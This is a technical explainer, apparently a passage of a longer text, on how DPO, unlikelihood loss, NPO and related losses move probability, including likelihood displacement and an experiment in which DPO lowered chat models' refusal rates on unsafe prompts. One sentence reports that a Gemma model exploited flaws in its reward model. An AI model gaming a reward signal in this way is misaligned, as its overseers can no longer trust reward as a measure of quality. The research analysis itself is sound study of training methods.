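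DPO always gives the likelihood and unlikelihood terms equal coefficients, so it cannot make the chosen token less likely when the chosen and rejected tokens share a softmax and the logits can move independently. If the chosen likelihood falls, either the two responses have diverged, so that their tokens follow different text, or the logits depend on shared features and cannot move independently.

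### How a step at one position reaches another

After two responses diverge, a push at a position in the rejected response still affects the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland separate this influence into three factors. If the model trains at one position and we observe another, the log-probabilities at the observed position change by approximately

−η × A × K × G.

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the trained position. In SFT, it is p minus the target. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the product of the logits' gradients at the two positions, and it determines how much of a logit change at one position carries over to the other. K tends to be large when the network processes the two contexts similarly. A turns logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting their weighted average, the same operation that gave us the threshold. The soup example amounts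 to setting K to the identity matrix.

Ren and Sutherland first illustrate the formula with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for other images of a 4. It also wrongly raises that probability for images of a 9 that look similar, and has almost no effect on images that look different.

For a preference pair there are two contributions. Leaving out the sums over positions, the change at an observed position is

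−η × A × (K_w G_w − K_l G_l),

where both G terms carry the pair weight. (The paper describes that weight as if each token had its own, but the loss gives one value for the whole pair.) Where the two responses still share their text, K_w equals K_l and the p terms cancel. Once they have diverged, K_w and K_l differ, so the cancellation is incomplete. If more of the rejected push than of the chosen push reaches a given position, the result resembles the last line of the code, with b larger than a.

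The proof of the squeezing effect covers less than this formula because Ren and Sutherland model only the push on the rejected response. They acknowledge in an appendix that the push on the chosen response would cancel it if the two responses had identical contexts. They expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar, and they leave the interaction of the two pushes to future work.

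Their account suggests that the source of the responses matters. If another model or a person wrote the rejected response, many of its tokens are probably unlikely under the policy, as "blue" was. A response sampled from the policy consists mostly of likely tokens, and lowering their probability spreads it over the alternatives.

### Tracking many responses during DPO

To test this on language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs. They used two datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also prepared texts that the models were never trained to give as answers to those prompts, including ChatGPT's rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses, chosen responses to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and shuffled words. They recorded the log-probability of each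 text during training.

During SFT, the chosen response became steadily more likely, while the rewordings rose slightly in probability and then declined. During DPO, every kind of text on the list ended up less likely. Their rates of decline fit the idea that pushing a response's probability up or down also moves the probability of similar text in the same direction. The chosen response declined more slowly than its rewordings, which were pushed up only indirectly. The rejected response declined faster than its rewordings, which declined faster than the rewordings of the chosen response.

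To find where the missing probability went, the researchers took the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. Over eight epochs of DPO, the sum rose from −113 to −63. By comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen response itself from −130 to −90. For a 100-token response, the rise under DPO would mean that the typical probability of the top token went from 0.32 to 0.53.

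This is good evidence that the next-token distributions became more concentrated, as squeezing predicts. It is weaker evidence about which complete responses gained probability. The sum isn't the log-probability of any text the model would write, because each top token follows the words of the chosen response rather than the earlier top tokens. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration could explain why models trained this way sometimes repeat phrases over and over.

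Two further experiments vary conditions that should affect how strong squeezing is. In one, the model had zero, one or ten epochs of SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. After longer SFT, the probabilities of the tracked texts fell faster, which Ren and Sutherland attribute to a more peaked distribution and a less likely rejected response. The chosen response would also be expected to fall faster under the KL divergence argument, in which SFT leaves it little room to rise, so its faster fall can't separate the two explanations. But that argument doesn't cover the shuffled words and unrelated sentences, whose probabilities also fell faster.

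In the other experiment, they fine-tuned on both the chosen and the rejected responses before running DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely. During DPO, the probabilities of the other texts then fell more slowly, and those of the top tokens rose more slowly. Before DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons against a model with ordinary SFT. After both had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six epochs, it won 67% and 54%. The intervention worked as the theory predicts, although the size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. The extra SFT also doubled the text the model had seen, which may itself have helped. Squeezing is still contested as an explanation of whole training runs, where both terms act at once.

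### The analysis in logit space

A more recent analysis explains why the top token gains so quickly. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same setting of a softmax layer on fixed features and treat the rejected term as training with a negative learning rate. They follow the residual, g = p − y, where y is the vector with a 1 for the trained token. To first order, one step turns it into

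new g = (I − ημH)g,

where I is the identity matrix and μ is the squared length of the feature vector. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, which for a softmax has the entries of p on its diagonal minus the products p_i p_j everywhere.

The eigenvectors of H are directions in which H only stretches a vector, and each eigenvalue λ is both the amount of stretching and the curvature of the loss in that direction. A step multiplies the residual along each eigenvector by 1 − ημλ. The residual shrinks when η is positive, as in ordinary training, and grows when η is negative, in both cases fastest where the curvature is high.

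For the four words after "The soup was", the non-zero eigenvalues are about 0.33, 0.12 and 0.01. The direction with the highest curvature raises "hot", lowers "good" and "cold", and barely involves "blue". The direction with the lowest curvature moves "blue" opposite to the other three. If μ is 1, a step of size 1 that pushes down "blue" multiplies the part of the residual along the highest-curvature direction by about 1.33, and the part along the lowest by only 1.01. Most of the movement is therefore among tokens that the training example doesn't contain.

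Luo and colleagues reproduced this on an artificial three-class problem. They trained on class 0 for ten epochs to imitate SFT, then pushed down class 1 with a negative learning rate. Classes 1 and 2 lost probability, and only class 0 gained. They also trained GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B with sharpness-aware minimisation, a modified optimiser that takes the gradient at slightly shifted parameters. With the right sign of shift, it slows growth along high-curvature directions. In both runs, the chosen responses became more likely and the model's most confident responses stopped gaining probability. This supports the link between curvature and squeezing, though the modified optimiser may also help DPO in other ways.

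The theory has the same gap as Ren and Sutherland's, since it treats the two terms separately and so leaves out the cancellation. Luo and colleagues also use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one phenomenon, but squeezing can occur without displacement, because it raises the chosen response's probability when that response is already the most likely one.

### Probability that moves to the opposite answer

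This last case occurs in the one-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, who defined likelihood displacement. They gave the model statements to agree or disagree with, and ran one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens before DPO. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
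|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and variants with a leading space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | mostly forms of "Yes" |

The probability falls most in the first row, but the outcome there is the least harmful because the model still agrees and only writes the word differently. In the other rows, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning, which Razin and colleagues call catastrophic displacement. This kind of displacement also occurred with IPO.

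These falls must come from the features that the logits share, because squeezing can't explain them. The two tokens follow the same prompt, so the p terms cancel. And since "No" had a probability of 0.85, pushing down "Never" alone should have made "No" even more likely.

A language model calculates each logit as the inner product of two vectors. One is the hidden embedding u, which the network computes from the text so far. The other is the token's output embedding W_k (Razin and colleagues call it the unembedding), which is the same in every context. Suppose training can change u freely. A DPO step moves it by a multiple of W_w − W_l, and so changes the logit of every token k by the same multiple of

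⟨W_k, W_w − W_l⟩.

Training raises the probability of every token whose output embedding points in the direction of the chosen token's embedding minus the rejected token's, whether or not that token resembles the chosen one. When the chosen and rejected tokens are close in meaning, the subtraction removes most of what their embeddings share, and what remains may have little to do with the chosen token.

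An invented two-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can gain probability. The first number measures how negative a word is and the second how ordinary it is as a one-word answer, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which means less negative and more ordinary. The inner product with this difference is 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 2 for "Yes", so "Yes" fits that description better than "No" does. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", moving u by 1.5 times the difference lowers "No" to 0.30 and "Never" to below 0.001, and raises "Yes" to 0.70.

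By DPO's measure, this training has gone well, because the log-ratio gap has grown by 3 nats. At β = 0.1 the error factor is still 0.43, so training continues in the same direction at nearly full strength. The example keeps the output embeddings fixed. If they are also trained, their update directly raises the logit of "No" and counteracts the fall. The net effect depends on the lengths and angles of the vectors in the particular model.

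### The CHES score

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings at different positions matter as well. Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which every hidden embedding is a free parameter. They find that the chosen response's log-probability depends on inner products between the hidden embeddings of the two responses, and on inner products among those of the chosen response itself. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the next-token probabilities. In the models and datasets they checked, most coefficients were positive, so they set all of them to 1. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

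CHES = ⟨U_w, U_l⟩ − ‖U_w‖²,

where U_w and U_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the positions of the chosen and the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen likelihood. The score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. This makes it much cheaper, because one forward pass over the dataset is enough.

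On UltraFeedback, the CHES similarity score predicted how the probability of chosen responses would change, while edit distance did not. In the same test on subsets of the data, the change was worse with each step up the CHES ranking. Chosen responses became more likely on the lowest-scoring pairs and much less likely on the highest-scoring ones. The same held on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, and with IPO. A simpler score, the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings, did not predict the change.

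Part of this success may come from length. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, the score would reduce to n_w(n_l − n_w), where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. The score would be 17,500 for a chosen response of 50 tokens and a rejected one of 400, and −140,000 with the lengths exchanged. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often had the longer rejected response. A long rejected response also tends to have a large gradient, which by itself lowers the chosen likelihood. They therefore filter data with a version of the score that averages the embeddings over positions, which gives zero in both examples.

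### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement can do harm in a realistic setting. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and if both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one. They trained with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

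| Refusal rate on the training prompts | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| After DPO on all pairs | 54.8% | 33.4% |

The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only purpose of the training, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall.

The composition of the data suggests the cause. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". The length-normalised CHES score tended to be higher when both responses were refusals or both were non-refusals than when only one was a refusal. The refusal rate dropped both when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals and when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

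The researchers next kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full dataset also raised it, but by less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. A smaller dataset means less training, which could by itself explain why the rate didn't fall, but not why it rose. In another run, which used responses from a varied set of other models and labels from human raters, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate didn't drop.

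This outcome complicates the advice that follows from squeezing. The responses in the harmful dataset came from the model itself, so they should have been fairly likely, which Ren and Sutherland consider the safer case. But two samples from one model often resemble each other, which is when Razin and colleagues expect displacement. The run without displacement used responses written by other models. A developer choosing pairs has to consider both how likely the rejected response is and how much it differs from the chosen one. Sampling from the policy tends to make the rejected response more likely, but also more similar to the chosen one.

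A related problem appears in reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and trains the policy to make those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that correct responses sometimes gained very little likelihood during this training, or lost some. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyses it with the same three factors, A, K and G, that explain DPO.

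### Responses outside the pair

The split into a likelihood term and an unlikelihood term names two responses and gives no direct information about any other. The first-order calculation does extend to a third response y, if we choose one and compute the gradient g_y of its log-probability. With C again the learning rate times the pair weight,

Δlog π(y|x) ≈ C(⟨g_y, g_w⟩ − ⟨g_y, g_l⟩).

A third response gains probability if its gradient overlaps more with the chosen gradient than with the rejected one. The changes in log-probability across all responses average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, so some responses must gain whenever others lose. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of just 20 tokens, so we can't compute a gradient for each. Razin and colleagues also derive a condition in terms of hidden embeddings for which responses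 gain, but concede that it is generally hard to say what kind of responses these will be. They chose refusals for their experiment partly because a judge can easily sort the results.

There are too many possible responses to check each one, but sampling from the policy is likely to find any that have gained a lot of probability. If a short answer now has a probability of 0.1, fifty samples have only about a 1 in 200 chance of missing it. For each sample, the log-ratio to the reference model shows how much probability that text has gained since training began. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so it is more useful to group them into kinds, such as refusals and compliant answers, or correct and incorrect solutions, and compare each kind's share before and after training. In the refusal experiment, this comparison would have revealed the failure, which the falling DPO loss and growing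 margin did not.

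## Comparing preference losses with supervised losses on negative examples

Preference losses need two responses to the same prompt, but bad outputs often have no second response to compare with, for instance when the output is private text that a model has memorised or a reply that a user reported. Supervised training can use such an output in three ways. Direct minimisation uses log π(y|x) as the loss, so gradient descent lowers the output's log-probability. This is SFT with the sign reversed, and papers on removing knowledge from models call it gradient ascent because it increases the SFT loss. The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of an unwanted token. Label-conditioned training adds a marker such as "bad answer" to the prompt and trains the model on the output with ordinary SFT, so no term in the loss lowers the output's probability.

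### The coefficients of the two push-down losses

To compare these losses with DPO, we need the number that multiplies ∇log p in each. Direct minimisation has the loss log p, so its coefficient is 1. For the unlikelihood loss, the derivative of p with respect to log p is p, and the chain rule gives

d[−log(1 − p)]/d(log p) = p/(1 − p).

The coefficient equals the token's odds, which are 9 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, but ∇log p shrinks. The gradient of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p. Multiplying 1 − p by each coefficient gives the amount by which a gradient descent step of size 1 on the logits lowers that logit.

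| Probability p | Coefficient, direct | Fall in logit, direct | Coefficient, unlikelihood | Fall in logit, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Direct minimisation acts most strongly on tokens the model is very unlikely to produce, where it mostly raises the probability of the most likely alternative. The unlikelihood loss concentrates instead on tokens the model is likely to produce, and its effect on the logits stays bounded.

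### Choosing which tokens to penalise

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position in ordinary text, they applied the SFT loss to the true next token and the unlikelihood loss, multiplied by a constant α, to every other token that had already appeared in the text. This choice of tokens needs no human labels and covers both repeats and overused common words.

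With one unwanted token, the step pushes the true token up with strength 1 and the unwanted one down with strength αp/(1 − p). At α = 1 and p = 0.5, these strengths are equal, and the step on the logits points in the same direction as a DPO step on two tokens that share a softmax. If p is higher, every other token gains probability as well.

In a second version, the model wrote 100-token continuations of real text, and the loss penalised only tokens that belonged to a repeated phrase. Welleck and colleagues call this sequence-level, but it still penalises each token separately. They tested both versions on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, which generated text by choosing the most likely token at each step. In the ordinary model's continuations, an average of 44% of four-token phrases were repeats. Training with the first version cut this to 28%, and 1,500 further updates that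 included the second version cut it to 6%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's continuations to the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons.

The loss would have almost no effect if p were the probability of a whole response. A response of 200 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. The coefficient would be about the same, and 32-bit arithmetic would round it to zero. The rejected response in the earlier worked pairs, with a log-probability of −55 under the reference, would get a coefficient of about 10⁻²⁴. Adam could not rescale such a small gradient, because it is far below the constant ε in the denominator. Direct minimisation doesn't have this problem, since its coefficient is 1 at any length.

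Applying the unlikelihood loss separately to every token of a bad response keeps the coefficients large, but it can penalise the wrong tokens. Suppose the rejected response is "The capital is Sydney", and the model gives "is" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.3. Their coefficients are 19 and 0.43, so the loss penalises a harmless word much more heavily than the mistake. DPO avoids this if the chosen response begins with the same words, because the gradients for those shared words cancel. The unlikelihood loss therefore suits faults that a developer can locate, such as a repeated phrase or a leaked phone number.

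### Slowing direct minimisation down with NPO

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen part of its training data. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model trained on biographies of 200 fictitious authors must forget some of them. When Zhang and colleagues used direct minimisation to remove 5% of the authors, the model at first moved closer to one that had never seen those biographies. It soon moved away again, its performance on everything else quickly dropped to zero, and it began to write gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

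They explain it with a linear classifier. Once the probability p of an unwanted label is near zero, the gradient on that label's weights is almost exactly the input vector. Each further step therefore moves the model by a constant amount, even though there is nothing left to forget, and the total distance grows linearly with the number of steps.

Their replacement, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), starts from DPO and drops the chosen response. If r is the unwanted response's log-ratio, the loss is

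L = −(2/β) log σ(−βr) = (2/β) log(1 + e^(βr)).

Differentiating with respect to r gives the coefficient on ∇log π(y|x):

(2/β) × β × e^(βr)/(1 + e^(βr)) = 2σ(βr).

At the start of training, r is zero and the coefficient is 1, as in direct minimisation. As the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference, the coefficient falls towards zero. At β = 0.1, it is 0.54 when r = −10 and 0.095 when r = −30. As β approaches zero, the coefficient approaches 1 for every r, so direct minimisation is a limiting case of NPO, as Zhang and colleagues prove.

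*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to a lower bound on its loss, which direct minimisation lacks. The bound alone can't explain the stability, because the NPO loss reaches its minimum only when the response's probability is zero, and a model could still move there quickly. NPO's updates also shrink as the probability falls, which matters more. Suppose each full-strength step lowers the log-probability by 1 nat and the gradients otherwise stay fixed. Under NPO, s = −βr then satisfies s + eˢ = 1 + 2βt after t steps.

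| Steps | Log-ratio, direct minimisation | Log-ratio, NPO with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −8 |
| 100 | −100 | −29 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −53 |

NPO's log-ratio falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO therefore approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than direct minimisation. They expect some divergence to be unavoidable in unlearning, so the developer still has to decide when to stop.

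Zhang and colleagues report that NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results on TOFU when forgetting 50% or more of the data, while earlier methods struggled with 10%. Their best results combined NPO with an SFT loss on the data the model should keep, so the coefficient is only part of what made the method work.

### What makes each push fade

Under the unlikelihood loss, the push against an unwanted token weakens as the token's probability falls. Under NPO, it weakens as the token's log-ratio to the reference model falls, and under DPO, as the pair's margin grows. The table gives the coefficients for a one-token bad output in four situations, with β = 0.1. Because Adam removes much of any overall scale, the coefficients are best compared down each column.

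| Bad token, policy | Bad token, reference | Chosen log-ratio | Direct | Unlikelihood | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.039 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +20 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.012 |

When training lowers the token's probability from 0.9 to 0.01, the unlikelihood coefficient falls to about a thousandth of its starting value, while the NPO and DPO coefficients stay above three quarters of theirs. Far below the reference, halving the token's probability halves the unlikelihood coefficient but reduces NPO's by only 7%. In the third row, where the token was never likely, the unlikelihood coefficient is close to zero, but the NPO and DPO coefficients are at their full starting values because they depend only on change from the reference.

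The last row shows the opposite weakness of a margin. The bad token is still the model's most likely output, but DPO has lost most of its weight on this pair because the chosen response has become much more likely than under the reference. A developer who needs an output to become rare should therefore check its probability directly, regardless of the margin.

A few lines of code reproduce the coefficients and show how the unlikelihood loss behaves on a whole response with a log-probability of −40.

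```python
import math, torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def coefficient(loss, logp):
    logp = torch.tensor(logp, requires_grad=True)
    loss(logp).backward()
    return round(logp.grad.item(), 4)

def unlikelihood(logp):
    return -torch.log1p(-logp.exp())

def npo(logp, ref=-40.0, beta=0.1):
    return 2 / beta * F.softplus(beta * (logp - ref))

print(coefficient(unlikelihood, math.log(0.9)))    # 9.0
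print(coefficient(unlikelihood, math.log(0.01)))   # 0.0101
print(coefficient(unlikelihood, -40.0))            # 0.0
print(coefficient(npo, -40.0))                     # 1.0
print(coefficient(npo, -60.0))                     # 0.2384
```

The losses also differ in the data and models they require.

| | Needs a chosen response? | Tokens it acts on | Reference model? | Loss bounded below? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
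| Direct minimisation | No | Whole response | No | No |
| Unlikelihood loss | No | Those the developer selects | No | Yes |
| Label-conditioned training | No | Whole response | No | Yes |
| NPO | No | Whole response | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | Both responses, minus any shared opening | Yes | Yes |

A loss that only lowers the probability of negative examples doesn't specify what the model should produce instead. Welleck and colleagues also trained on the true next token, which provides that information.

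### Training on bad outputs under a label

Label-conditioned training teaches the model to produce good outputs after one marker and bad outputs after another, and the deployed system always adds the marker for good outputs. Both parts of the loss are SFT losses, so neither trains the model to lower an output's probability, the loss can't fall below zero, and no coefficient needs to shrink during training.

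The method works only if the model learns to attend to the marker. Because the model uses the same parameters in every context, training it to imitate a harmful answer after the "bad" marker may also make that answer more likely after the "good" one. A developer can check for this by comparing the answer's log-probability after each marker during training. The model can also still produce bad outputs, and anyone who can insert the "bad" marker can request them.

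If the model learns both distributions accurately, the difference log π(y|x, good) − log π(y|x, bad) measures how strongly the text of y indicates the good label over the bad one. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested a closely related score that uses two separately trained models instead of two markers. They trained one small set of added weights on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on incorrect answers, both with the ordinary SFT loss. Their system, Likra, picks the answer with the largest difference between the two log-probabilities. The table gives its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations.

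| Model and test | Before training | SFT on correct answers | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the gain came suddenly. On ARC with Mistral 7B, going from 64 to 128 incorrect answers added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Replacing the model trained on correct answers with the untrained model gave a similar learning curve. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the incorrect answers bring out knowledge the model already has, since a few hundred incorrect answers can't contain much information about the test questions.

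Their likelihood measurements support part of this account. Training on correct answers made those answers more likely but barely lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers made them more likely and correct answers less likely, even though this model never saw a correct answer during fine-tuning.

Some of the improvement may come simply from subtracting one model's score from the other's. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the wrong answers with text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano" in reply to a science question, Likra still reached about 70% on ARC. Both models tend to favour common phrases, and the subtraction reduces that preference whatever the second model has learned. The model of wrong answers may also have learned how test-writers phrase them. Plausible wrong answers helped most, so their content matters too. The experiment doesn't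 show how well the method would work for writing text, because Likra can only score answers it is given.

### The "Unlikelihood" baseline in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline that they named "Unlikelihood" and credited to Welleck and colleagues, but it uses a different loss. It maximises log π(y_w|x) and minimises log π(y_l|x), which amounts to

L = −log π(y_w|x) + α log π(y_l|x).

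The chosen coefficient is 1 and the rejected coefficient is α, both constant throughout training. The rejected term directly minimises log π(y_l|x), which can fall without limit, so the term has no lower bound for any positive α.

"Direct Preference Optimization" tested an unlikelihood baseline on writing positive film reviews, with α at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. DPO reached higher rewards while staying closer to the reference model. The paper left the baseline out of its summarisation and dialogue comparisons because the responses were mostly meaningless. Two of the baseline's TL;DR summaries, shown in an appendix, begin with a few relevant words and then repeat "when" over and over, the kind of output Welleck and colleagues designed their unlikelihood loss to prevent.

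In the main text, Rafailov and colleagues take the baseline's failure as evidence that DPO's weight is important. In the appendix, they attribute it to "unconstrained likelihood minimization". The two explanations are compatible, because DPO's weight shrinks as the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, while the baseline's weight stays constant.

The comparison doesn't isolate the weight, though, because several things differ between the two losses:

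- The baseline has no reference model, which DPO uses only to set the weight. But a weight can also fade without a reference, as in SimPO and the original hinge loss, and the baseline can't show whether such a weight would have prevented the failure.
- The baseline has no β. Its chosen coefficient is 1, whereas DPO's pair weight starts at β/2. The RMSprop optimiser cancels most of this difference in scale, but β also determines how soon the DPO weight fades.
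- For any α below 1, the chosen gradient has a larger coefficient than the rejected one. DPO gives them equal coefficients.

At α = 1 the last difference disappears, and the baseline follows the DPO gradient with the pair weight fixed at 1. Rafailov and colleagues don't report which α produced the repetitive summaries. Two samples are also too few to show how often the failure occurs, so the result is stronger evidence that unlimited minimisation can ruin a model than that preventing this requires DPO's particular weight.

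### Adding a KL penalty to direct minimisation

A fading weight is one way to limit direct minimisation, and an explicit penalty is another. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, maximise

α × (average log π of accepted responses) − (1 − α) × (average log π of rejected responses) − β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The accepted and rejected responses don't have to come in pairs, and α can be 1 or 0 when only one kind is available. The KL divergence here equals a constant minus the average of log π over responses sampled from the reference, so penalising it works like SFT on such responses.

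We can see what this does when there are only rejected responses, so α = 0. Let q(y) be the share of each response among the rejected ones. Up to a constant, the objective is the sum over all responses of

[βπ_ref(y|x) − q(y)] log π(y|x).

If a response's bracket is negative, the objective rises without limit as that response's probability goes to zero. If no bracket is negative, the best policy is proportional to the brackets. Suppose the reference gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge rejects only the third. At β = 5 the brackets are 2.5, 1.5 and 0, so the best policy is 0.625, 0.375 and 0, which is the reference with the rejected response removed. At β = 10 the third response keeps a probability of 0.11. At β = 2 its bracket is −0.6, and training is as unstable as plain direct minimisation.

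The smallest safe β is thus 1 divided by the probability that the reference produces a rejected response. If the code averages the rejected term over the whole batch, the threshold is 1. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give β > 1 − α as the condition for stable learning, which also puts the threshold at 1 when α = 0. In simulated control tasks, learning from rejections alone needed β above 1, but β had little effect when learning used only acceptances.

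One experiment tested how much rejected actions add when training a robot policy to stack objects from camera images. The dataset held 140,000 episodes, many of them bad, and a learned value function marked the actions in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted or rejected. Behavioural cloning, which is SFT on actions, used all the episodes.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning all episodes | 24 |
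| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Cloning and accepted actions | 26 |
| Cloning and rejected actions | 77 |
| Cloning, accepted and rejected actions | 93 |

Rejections helped far more than acceptances here, because cloning had already taught the policy both good and bad behaviour, and only the rejections showed which was which. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong.

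They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2B on 500,000 chat prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two counted as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. Training on both accepted and rejected responses raised the reward faster than training on either alone, and the results were competitive with DPO. Training on rejected responses alone also raised the reward if β was large enough. However, the model trained on both also exploited flaws in the reward model soonest, and its win rate as judged by GPT-4 dropped later in training, so a faster rise in reward is weak evidence of a better model.

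### SFT, unlikelihood and DPO on the same task

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained one model with SFT, the unlikelihood loss and DPO on questions that contain a negation, in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. Language models often still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?". The bad output is the model's own answer to the question without the negation, and a good answer is anything else of the right kind, such as another city.

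The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of original and negated questions for two epochs. The SFT target was an answer borrowed from another question about the same relation. DPO used this answer as the chosen response and the model's original answer as the rejected one, with β = 0.1. The unlikelihood loss penalised each token of the original answer and had no positive target. All runs included a KL penalty that kept the model's answers to the original questions unchanged.

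The table gives results on new questions from the training benchmark. "Right kind" is the share of changed answers that belong to the correct category. Diversity is one minus the share of the most common answer in each group of questions.

| | Answer changed | Right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| SFT | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% |
| Unlikelihood loss | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
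| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% |

SFT taught the model to give nearly the same answer to every question in a group. The unlikelihood loss and DPO almost eliminated the original answers, but about half of the replacements were of the wrong kind. On five other benchmarks, the share of the right kind was 99% for SFT, 58% for the unlikelihood loss and 53% for DPO. General ability changed little. The average score on four standard tests was 78.0% before training and between 77.0% and 78.0% after.

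The unlikelihood loss unsurprisingly produced answers of the wrong kind, since it had no positive target. The DPO result is more informative, because every chosen answer was of the right kind. It may be partly due to the design, in which Yoon and colleagues drew a new chosen answer for each question in each epoch but kept the same rejected answer. This spread the upward pushes over many answers and concentrated the downward pushes on one. Much of the probability then seems to have gone to responses outside the pair, as it did in the refusal experiment.

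The unlikelihood loss's weight also shrinks faster than DPO's in this experiment. Yoon and colleagues multiplied the unlikelihood loss by 0.01, so for a one-token answer its weight equals DPO's starting weight of 0.05 when the answer has a probability of 0.83. Once training has lowered that probability to 0.1, the unlikelihood weight is 0.001, while the DPO weight is still about 0.045 if the chosen answer's log-ratio hasn't changed. This may be why DPO changed 99% of answers on the other benchmarks and the unlikelihood loss changed 89%.

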